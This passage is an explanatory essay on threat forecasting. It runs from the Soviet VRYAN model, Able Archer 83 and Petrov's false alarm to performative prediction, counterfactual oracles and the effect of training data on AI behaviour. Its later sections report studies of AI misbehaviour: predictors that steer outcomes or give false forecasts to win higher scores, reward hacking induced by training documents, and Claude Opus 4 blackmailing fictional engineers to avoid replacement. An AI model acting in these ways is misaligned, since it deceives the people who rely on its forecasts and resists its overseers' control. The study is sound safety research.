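The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board says the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack "might be justified". It also mentions an attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would identify the source of this claim. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and the model was apparently not connected to any military plans.

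The model measured strength, but the KGB wanted to know about intentions. Its analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. Under this assumption, the Soviet Union could seem to be in growing danger even if nobody in Washington was planning anything. Suppose that American power grew by 3% a year from 1984 and Soviet power did not grow at all. After four years, the score would be

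$$\frac{45}{1.03^4} \approx 40,$$

so a weak economy alone would have set off the warning. The score also couldn't distinguish a rival that was arming to attack from one that was arming to deter an attack.

Most of the model's 40,000 weights must also have been guesses, because nobody can estimate that many from one war. But nearly all the leaders who received the results had trained as engineers, and the board suspects that they gave particular authority to a number from a computer. The KGB had also told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could not assess the balance of power without the model.

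Later events contradicted the assumption behind the score. The Soviet Union became much weaker and broke up in 1991, but the United States did not attack. Even so, Soviet intelligence did not cancel RYAN until November 1991, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA.

### Agents who reported what they doubted

The KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, announced the search in two secret speeches to his officers in March and May 1981. He told them that their main task was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, found the texts of the speeches in Ukraine.

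The fear had some basis. American ships and aircraft had been probing the edges of Soviet territory since February, exposing gaps in its radar cover. Fischer also points to the memory of June 1941, when Stalin dismissed many accurate warnings of the German invasion. RYAN instead looked for evidence of the worst case, which made another missed attack less likely but increased the risk of false alarms.

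In February 1983, the KGB sent its stations in Western countries a list of things to watch, including evacuation plans for government leaders, civil defence shelters, blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders. In other orders, it asked about lights burning late in government offices, the mass slaughter of cattle, and movements of gold and rare paintings. The London station had to monitor the price of donated blood, although British donors are not paid.

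Some of these ideas probably came from old files. Before Germany invaded in 1941, Soviet military intelligence tracked the price of mutton in occupied Europe, expecting Germany to slaughter large numbers of sheep to make winter coats for its soldiers. Hitler expected to win before winter, so he didn't order the coats. An indicator like this depends on guessing correctly how the enemy will prepare.

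The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes how the search came to feed on itself:

1. Moscow assumed that an attack was possible and ordered its stations to look for preparations. Stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.
2. Officers reported signs that they did not believe in. None of the political officers working on RYAN in London thought an attack was near, and two of them told the station chief that Moscow was mistaken.
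3. The reports lost their context on the way. In March 1984, the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance".
4. Moscow treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more. It praised London for a report on a local campaign to recruit blood donors.

Treating required reports as independent evidence can make an attack seem far more likely than it is. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 1 in 10,000 chance, and each alarming report is 1.5 times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if one isn't. Twenty independent reports then multiply the odds by $1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$ and raise the probability to about 25%. But the number of reports in Moscow mostly reflected how hard Moscow had been asking for them, because officers who have to send something every two weeks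 will send alarming reports whether or not an attack is coming. Each such report multiplies the odds by about one, so twenty of them should leave the probability at 1 in 10,000.

A language model told to search the news for signs of an attack could cause the same problem, because it will find some in any week. Its users need to know how many signs it finds in weeks when nobody is planning an attack.

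Most of the detail about London probably comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. But doubts about RYAN also appear in East German files. In a 1984 note, Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote about the danger of being deceived by the indicators. According to the National Security Archive, he wanted constant checks on whether a development really amounted to a crisis.

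### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the fictional war, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO first used a few nuclear weapons against cities in Eastern Europe, and when that failed to stop the invasion, it launched an all-out attack.

NATO ran this exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence routinely monitored it. The 1983 version had some new features. NATO tested new procedures for sending nuclear orders, and in the script, its forces went from normal readiness through each stage of alert instead of starting at full alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

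This looked very suspicious to anyone using the RYAN instructions. The February orders said that a real attack would probably be disguised as training, and that the strike would come seven to ten days after a preliminary decision. Soviet planners found the idea natural because they had used exercises this way themselves, including before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. But if an attack and an exercise look the same, seeing an exercise is very weak evidence of an attack. Earlier Able Archer exercises had all ended peacefully, which was a good reason to expect the same of this one.

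According to Gordievsky, the KGB sent its stations an urgent cable on 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to an attack might have begun. The board lists several military reactions:

- The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.
- Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
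- Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- Some units stood ready around the clock to take off within 30 minutes.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert. He advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. Doing so could have given Soviet intelligence a real American alert to report. The Soviet alert ended on 11 November. The board concluded that American officers acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear a surprise attack.

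### How close the two sides came to war

Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took Able Archer. The board had no doubt that the exercise had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how much. It concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

Fischer agrees that Soviet leaders truly feared an attack in these years, but doubts that Able Archer alarmed them much. When an American researcher asked senior Soviet political and military officials about the exercise, none had heard of it. The urgent cable that Gordievsky described is also missing from the KGB documents he later published.

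*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and was little more than a research project. It traces the story of a near-war to four versions of Gordievsky's memories. None of Gordievsky's published documents directly links RYAN to Able Archer. Soviet officials' memoirs don't mention the exercise either, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, considered the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September the most dangerous moment of the decade. Historians who use Eastern European archives tend to find less danger than those who use only Western ones.

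Able Archer's absence from the memoirs is weaker evidence than it seems, because Soviet officials generally knew the manoeuvres by the name of the larger series, Autumn Forge, as the National Security Archive points out. In 1990, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet general staff, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge among NATO's most dangerous exercises. In February 1984, a confidential Soviet military journal analysed both by name and warned that such exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack.

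The two sides also interpret some of the same documents differently. In July 1981, Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles quotes this as evidence that Andropov understood American restraint, but the National Security Archive's version also includes the sentence "Maybe I am wrong."

Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces during the exercise, gave perhaps the most useful account. He recalled that his forces went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six to eight hours. They knew that NATO was holding an exercise but could not rule out an attack, and they never came close to launching. Yesin had also served in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis, which he remembered as more tense.

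There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack and that some of their forces prepared for one. The evidence that they nearly launched is poor, and the National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent launch. VRYAN's exact role is also uncertain. The clearest examples of its reports adding to the fear date from March 1984, so they can't explain what happened in November 1983. VRYAN is therefore better evidence of how such a system can become dangerous than of how often it leads to war.

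American analysts made a different mistake. In two official estimates in 1984, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They treated talk of war as propaganda and noted that only selected units had gone on alert. The board mainly criticized the analysts for defending a single conclusion without considering what would happen if it was wrong. It recommended rating each explanation separately for its likelihood and for the danger of wrongly rejecting it.

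Suppose there was only a 20% chance the Soviet fear was real, and that if it was, a provocative exercise had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. The exercise would then carry a 0.2% risk of nuclear war, which is far too high for a few days of training. NATO could have easily reduced that risk by changing the exercise, even though most analysts thought the fear was propaganda.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

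Six weeks before Able Archer, another Soviet warning system produced a false alarm that was much easier to recognise. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for satellites that detected missile launches. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon four more.

Petrov's job was to report warnings to his superiors, who could pass them to the country's leaders. He had no authority to launch anything. The satellites gave about 30 minutes' notice of missiles from the United States, and the board estimated that the leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response. Petrov reported that the warning was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

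He knew several things the software did not take into account. An American first strike would almost certainly have involved hundreds of missiles, because a handful would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could detect an incoming missile only about 13 minutes before impact, so they would also have shown nothing for roughly the first 17 minutes of a real attack.

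The number of missiles made a large difference. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a fault that produced such an alarm was 1 in 1,000. Someone who knew only that the alarm had gone off should have put the chance of an attack at about 9%. But if only one attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, the odds become

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.01}{0.001} = \frac{1}{1000},$$

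or about 0.1%. These figures are invented, and Petrov himself later put the odds at about even. His decision still shows what a human reviewer can contribute. He compared the alarm with what an attack would look like, whereas the software only checked whether the satellite signal looked like a launch.

A reviewer can do this only with knowledge or evidence from outside the system. If Petrov had worked with VRYAN's score, he could have seen that it was 45 but not whether the 40,000 weights behind it made sense. He would also have had less reason to suspect a false alarm if the fault had shown 500 missiles instead of five.

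### When pre-emption raises the total risk

Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$, and an action would remove a share $r$ of that risk but has a probability $c$ of causing an equally bad catastrophe itself. When these risks are small, the total after acting is approximately

$$(1-r)p + c.$$

This is higher than the original risk whenever

$$c > rp.$$

An action that halves a 1% threat but has a 1% chance of causing the same disaster raises the total risk from 1% to 1.5%. It reduces the total risk only if its chance of causing the disaster is below 0.5%. Under the general rule for acting, this danger counts as one of the action's harms.

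The comparison requires forecasts of both the threat and the danger of acting on it, but a threat predictor usually supplies only the first. If an action would halve the threat but has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster itself, it does more good than harm when the threat is 1%. If the true threat is only 0.1%, the action removes just 0.05 percentage points of risk and does more harm than good. The danger of acting also adds up over repeated false alarms. A response with a 1% chance of starting a war each time has about a 10% chance of starting one if a government uses it ten times.

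A nuclear first strike is the extreme case because it makes nuclear war almost certain. That puts $c$ close to 1, so no forecast could justify it for humanity as a whole. A military planner who counts only their own country's dead may see the choice differently. Suppose Soviet planners expected 100 million Soviet deaths if the United States struck first and 60 million if the Soviet Union did. Striking first would then look better to them whenever they thought an American attack was more than 60% likely. A predictor built to protect one country can therefore recommend an action that is terrible for everyone else.

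That temptation is greatest when waiting might leave a country unable to retaliate. The board thought VRYAN would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

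The Soviet Union later reduced the problem by moving more of its weapons to mobile launchers and submarines, which are harder to destroy. The board expected highly survivable mobile platforms to make up 75% of the strategic force by the late 1990s, compared with 25% in 1979. A country that can still retaliate after a first strike has much less reason to act on an uncertain prediction, which can make a false alarm less dangerous even if the predictor is no more accurate.

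### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have started to test how language models behave in this kind of crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another over a total of 329 turns. On each turn they could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

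At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, although some temporarily reduced the violence. In 86% of the games, accidents built into the simulation made an action more severe than the model had intended.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached. A warning of a first strike creates the same time pressure, so a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may give very different advice in a real emergency.

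The study is a good reason not to assume that a language model shares people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't show that a model advising a government would recommend nuclear war 95% of the time, because the models were playing leaders in a game where nobody would die and where the list of options made nuclear weapons an obvious move. Developers have also released newer models since the study.

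*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested the advice models give rather than how they play, and found large differences between them. It gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as military escalation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Most of the scenarios did not involve nuclear weapons, and all of these models are now old. But the differences suggest that a government could get more aggressive advice by switching to another company's model.

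Neither study tested RYAN's central mistake, which was to treat repeated reports as independent evidence of an attack. Researchers could give a model twenty alarming reports that all come from one newspaper story and measure how much its estimated chance of an attack rises. They could then run the same crisis with and without a ten-minute deadline, and with a false alarm of five missiles or 500. A model whose advice changes when only the deadline changes should not advise anyone who can order a strike.

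## Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the chance that it comes true. A warning of a pandemic may persuade governments to prepare, which makes the pandemic less likely. A forecast of war can lead both sides to arm, which makes war more likely, and this was the danger with VRYAN. Policymakers have long known about this effect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a theory of it, including what it means for such a forecast to be correct. The theory also shows a problem with rewarding predictors for accuracy, because the forecast with the best expected score may be false or may help to cause a disaster.

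### The response curve

Let $p$ be the probability that a predictor announces and $f(p)$ the true probability of the event once people have heard the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is still correct after people react. Such a $p$ is a fixed point of $f$.

Take a crisis between two nuclear powers in which every rise in the forecast leads both sides to mobilise more forces:

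$$f(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p.$$

In this example, publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing a forecast of 0%, and the chance of war is 2%. Announcing 2% raises it to 3.8%. If the team corrects its forecast to 3.8%, the chance rises again, to 5.4%. After ten corrections the forecast is nearly 14%, and it eventually settles at $0.02/0.1 = 20\%$. The team made every correction honestly, but the chance of war is now ten times what it would have been without a forecast.

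Warnings of a pandemic usually work the other way. Suppose that

$$f(p) = 0.5 - 0.8p$$

for forecasts up to 62.5%, above which the response removes the risk entirely. Without a warning, the chance is 50%. Announcing 50% causes such a strong response that the chance falls to 10%. A corrected forecast of 10% then makes people relax, and the chance rises to 42%. The swings shrink until the forecast settles at $0.5/1.8 \approx 28\%$. If people reacted a little more strongly, so that each extra point in the forecast cut the risk by more than a point, the swings would grow instead. Someone watching a weekly dashboard could easily mistake them for news.

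A predictor with a good record can still be harmful. If it gave a 20% chance of war in each of a hundred crises like the first one, about 20 would end in war and it would look perfectly calibrated, although only about two would have ended that way without the forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its forecasts pass every feasible statistical test against those outcomes.

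Some forecast will always remain correct after people respond to it, provided the true risk doesn't jump as the published forecast changes. A rule that triggers action at a set forecast creates such a jump. Suppose officials have promised to close a border if the forecast risk of an outbreak reaches 10%, and the true risk is 15% with the border open and 3% with it closed. Any forecast of 10% or more would be too high because the border would close, and any lower forecast would be too low because it would stay open. No single number can be correct, so the predictor has to publish the risk for each case.

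### Why rewarding accuracy can produce false forecasts

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption openly in an early paper on scoring in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. If the forecast does affect the outcome, the earlier formula for the expected score becomes

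$$\big(p - f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big).$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. The second penalises an uncertain outcome, and is smallest when the event is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Normally a forecaster cannot affect the second term, but here the forecast can make the outcome more predictable.

In the pandemic example, the expected score is $2.6p^2 - 1.8p + 0.5$. It is lowest when the predictor announces about 35%, after which the true chance is about 22%. The score is then 0.188, compared with 0.201 for the self-consistent 28%. The exaggeration makes a pandemic less likely, but officials will notice that the forecasts are too high and start to discount them, and then even an accurate warning will get a weaker response.

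In the war example, the predictor scores best by announcing 0%, after which the true chance is 2%. This forecast is falsely reassuring, but it is also the safest. With a different curve, the same reward can be dangerous. If 20% and 99% are both self-consistent, their expected squared errors are $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. A predictor that maximises its score would therefore choose 99% and bring on a nearly certain war, even though its forecast would be accurate. If the self-consistent forecasts were 1% and 80%, it would choose 1%, because the reward favours whichever self-consistent forecast is closer to certainty.

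*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that publishing any of them makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09, where lower is better. But the lowest possible score, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which leads readers to withdraw their money and makes the chance of a run about 95%.

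Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for any scoring rule, there are response curves on which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about the curve, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent. In simulations with two or five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

For the Brier score and a smooth curve, the size of the error at such a forecast follows from a simple formula:

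$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of the response curve. This has an awkward consequence for rare threats. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, and raising the forecast from 0% to 1% would prompt enough caution to cut that by a tenth. The slope is then only −0.01, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.6%, six times too high. The predictor gains only about 0.00002 in expected score from the exaggeration, so training might never find it. But nobody could rule it out by pointing out how little influence the forecast has.

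Changing the scoring rule is only a partial solution. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error as small as the developer likes, but under these rules accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as whether the next catastrophe will come from war, disease or AI, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that also includes audits.

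Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores where such a reward could lead. A company builds a machine to make accurate forecasts, and people begin to act on them, so stocks rise because the machine forecast a rise. The company's staff come to suspect that the machine is making the world easier to predict. The story also considers the opposite danger, that people could profit by betting against a trusted forecast and then making it false.

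### What training would have to reward

A predictor can improve its score by learning more about the world or by changing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these learning and steering in their review of the field, *Performative Prediction*. Whether training encourages learning or steering depends on how it uses the outcomes.

One method treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. In the pandemic example, a predictor trained this way stays at 28%, because events given a 28% chance happen 28% of the time. Another method tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score best. Announcing 30% has an expected score of 0.194, which is better than the 0.201 for 28%, so a predictor trained this way would keep moving up towards 35%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the first method can lead to self-consistent forecasts and the second leads to score-maximising ones.

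Training therefore rewards steering only if people act on the predictor's forecasts, the outcomes feed back into its training, and the training compares the scores of different announcements. Language models' initial training does not meet these conditions, because they learn to predict text that people have already written. Further training on resolved questions does not meet them either, even with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), because no announcement can change an outcome that is already fixed. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* argues that a system that learns only from past data has no incentive to represent the effects of its own output. One reply is that the lack of an incentive may not guarantee that a system won't do so.

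A company that trained a widely read predictor on its own live forecasts would meet all three conditions. The same pressure could arise without training if a company published forecasts from ten versions of a model and kept the version with the best live record. Tournament bots currently have almost no influence on outcomes such as the number of cars Tesla delivers, so there is little steering to reward. Bank runs, elections and markets are more worrying because they react to forecasts within days and provide plenty of feedback. Existential catastrophes provide none, so a predictor could only learn to steer outcomes on ordinary questions and carry that tendency over.

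The safer training method can still settle on a bad forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of systems that learn continuously will end up with forecasts that retraining no longer changes. But if forecasts of 20%, 60% and 99% are all self-consistent, a system that starts at 70% may settle at 99% because it started too high. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the worst possible expected loss. Developers should therefore check where else the forecasts could have settled, as well as whether they are accurate.

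### A warning that works looks like a false alarm

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The projection may have helped bring about the response that contained the disease, but it may also have been too high from the start, and the final count is consistent with either explanation.

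Under ordinary scoring, a forecaster who gives a useful warning can score worse than one who waits. Suppose forecaster A announces a 50% chance of a pandemic, governments respond, and the chance falls to 10%. Forecaster B waits for the response, then announces 10%. A's expected Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.09, where lower is better, even though B's forecast was correct only because of A's warning. A government that kept the forecaster with the better record would dismiss A, leaving nobody to give the next warning.

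Experts may also distort their forecasts for good reasons. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists sound gloomier in the media than in their papers because a forecast that assumed strong climate policies could weaken support for those policies. As in the border example, it proposes giving two forecasts, one that assumes no response and one that assumes a response.

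Evaluators can sometimes tell a successful warning from a false alarm by looking at places or times that the response didn't reach. In 1976, the southern hemisphere's winter passed without a swine flu epidemic before vaccinations began, so the threat was almost certainly weaker than officials had feared. Evaluators can't make this kind of comparison when a single intervention ends a global threat.

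### Forecasts that assume nobody acts

Officials deciding whether to act need the forecast without a response, $P(X \mid \text{no action})$. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors, who estimate a patient's risk of an illness in order to prevent it. Doctors can compare their estimates with what happened to thousands of untreated patients, but for an existential threat there is only one world. Nobody can check whether the original forecast was right if governments act, or if they don't and everyone dies.

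For smaller threats, the cases that do get scored are misleading because officials are most likely to ignore warnings they find unconvincing. A predictor's record on ignored warnings is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its convincing warnings are. "No action" is also hard to define, because companies and ordinary people react to a warning even if their government doesn't. The forecasting question should list the actions it rules out, such as travel restrictions or a new vaccine.

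Conditional forecasts can also let a predictor steer the decision. Suppose leaders in a nuclear crisis will choose whichever of two plans has the lower forecast chance of war. The true chance is 30% for negotiations and 95% for a blockade. A predictor that reports these chances leads them to negotiate, and its expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A predictor that reports 100% for negotiations and 95% for the blockade leads them to choose the blockade, and its expected score is 0.0475. Its false forecast about negotiations doesn't worsen its score, because the leaders don't negotiate and that forecast is never tested.

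### Randomised decisions

A lottery can remove the reward for that lie. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability that the leaders choose plan $a$, and let $B_a$ be the expected Brier score of the forecast for that plan. If evaluators divide the score for the chosen plan by the probability of choosing it, the predictor's expected score is

$$\sum_a \pi_a \frac{B_a}{\pi_a} = \sum_a B_a.$$

The probabilities cancel out, so the predictor gains nothing by changing which plan the leaders favour. Its best strategy is to give an honest forecast for each plan. This works only if every plan has some chance of being chosen, including the terrible ones.

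In the nuclear crisis, a 1-in-1,000 chance of choosing the blockade would add 0.065 percentage points to the risk of war, more than AIRO's 0.04% forecast for a global catastrophe within 12 months. Leaders would almost certainly ignore the lottery if it selected the blockade, and a predictor that had learned this would again have an incentive to give false forecasts. Randomisation is much more useful for decisions with small stakes, such as which airports get extra disease screening this month. It can also help evaluators measure a response curve, for example by publishing randomly chosen forecasts a week later than the others.

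### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to score a predictor only when nobody has seen its answer. An oracle here is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question, such as how likely an epidemic is this year.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure.
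3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the hidden answer and gives the reward.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. Its best answer is the probability of the event if its forecast stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

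This kind of error can be useful in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. The table compares the three kinds of predictor on the two response curves from earlier, assuming people react to each announced number in the same way.

| Predictor | War: forecast | War: true chance afterwards | Pandemic: forecast | Pandemic: true chance afterwards |
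|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| Maximises its score | 0% | 2% | 35% | 22% |
| Scored only when hidden | 2% | 3.8% | 50% | 10% |

The hidden-score predictor does well on both curves, but it would be hard to use for existential threats because each erasure withholds a real warning. In the pandemic example, a withheld warning leaves the risk at 50% instead of 10%, so hiding one warning in a hundred raises the average risk per threat by 0.4 percentage points. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by confining erasures to the oracle's model of the world, but the accuracy of that model then limits the accuracy of the forecasts.

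The automatic scorer also has to survive. If a catastrophe would destroy it, the oracle can receive a reward only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score whenever it is scored.

Using several predictors causes a further problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first may anticipate this and forecast what happens when people have already been warned. If one of AIRO's four models were hidden, the public would still see warnings from the other three, and the hidden model would learn to forecast 10% instead of 50%. If developers trained all four this way, each model's forecast would assume that the public had been warned by the others.

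Armstrong and O'Rourke also recommend asking questions whose answers don't depend on whether anybody knows them. What path an asteroid would take without a deflection mission is a good example, but whether a government will start a war is not.

### Predictors that imitate other AI systems

Besides estimating probabilities, a language model can predict the text of a document. Someone might ask it to continue a 2030 research paper on how to keep advanced AI under control, hoping to get the contents early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that the model has to predict who would write such a paper, and that the most likely author may be another AI system with harmful aims. An accurate prediction would then match what that system would write, including any attempt to mislead the reader.

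The danger increases with the difficulty of the request. Suppose the model puts the chance that a harmful superintelligent AI already exists at 1%. If it does, there is a 20% chance that an apparently brilliant solution will appear. If it doesn't, there is a 0.1% chance that people will produce one. The probability that the harmful AI wrote the paper is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 67\%.$$

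An ordinary weather report would appear whether or not a harmful AI existed, so it would leave the chance that one exists at 1%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that asking a predictive model for more means assuming something less likely, which increases this risk. It also concludes that the approach could still do much better than hoping for a good outcome, as long as the model assigns a probability well under 50% to such an AI already existing.

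A team that forecasts catastrophes is safer asking a model for a probability than for a complete plan to prevent a catastrophe. A false probability can mislead officials, but they can at least understand what it claims, while a plan can contain steps whose purpose they don't understand. Specifying a human author in the prompt helps only if the model treats that as true, which becomes less likely as AI systems write more of the world's text.

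Modelling other predictors can also produce self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that simulates another predictor, which simulates a third, and so on. Each one predicts what would happen after the forecast it simulates is made, just as the team in the war example kept correcting its own forecast. The result moves towards a fixed point even if the first predictor doesn't account for any effect of its own output.

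### Text that predicts AI misbehaviour

Warnings about AI can affect the systems they describe, because developers train language models on text that includes such warnings. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might learn that AI systems behave this way. The first evidence came from experiments with invented documents. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on documents saying that the company's Claude models often engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples to copy. In the largest model, these documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while documents saying that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5%.

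Realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removed most of the worst effects. The experiment also used about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) on this one subject, which is far more concentrated than ordinary web text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four fairly small models from scratch, with invented documents about AI systems making up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. In one scenario, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI system designing its successor could make it follow either the developers' goals or the system's own. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the invented documents described situations like those in only one set.

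| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the models choose better, which is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI affects them. Adding documents about misbehaviour had only a small effect, which did not extend to the other questions. After post-training, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Documents about well-behaved AI had a larger and more lasting effect. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned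 action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. These were small models answering two-option questions, so the results may not apply to an AI agent working on its own for days.

Anthropic has reported a similar effect in larger models. In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being replaced. According to Euronews (2026), the company publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the behaviour largely to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from earlier text, most likely including science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's intended values cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

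That result shows that good examples help, but it doesn't prove that bad ones caused the blackmail. A small set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas worked even better on the same kind of test, although those conversations had nothing to do with stories about evil AI.

These experiments give forecasters little reason to stop publishing warnings about AI. People need the warnings, and developers can filter them out of training data or, better, add many examples of AI systems that behave well. Neither step makes up for later training that rewards bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, because it helps developers find flaws. The documents were meant to ensure that if the model learned to cheat, it wouldn't start misbehaving more widely.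 The misbehaviour still spread, and Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent this.

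## Dangerous knowledge, planted signals and biased forecasters

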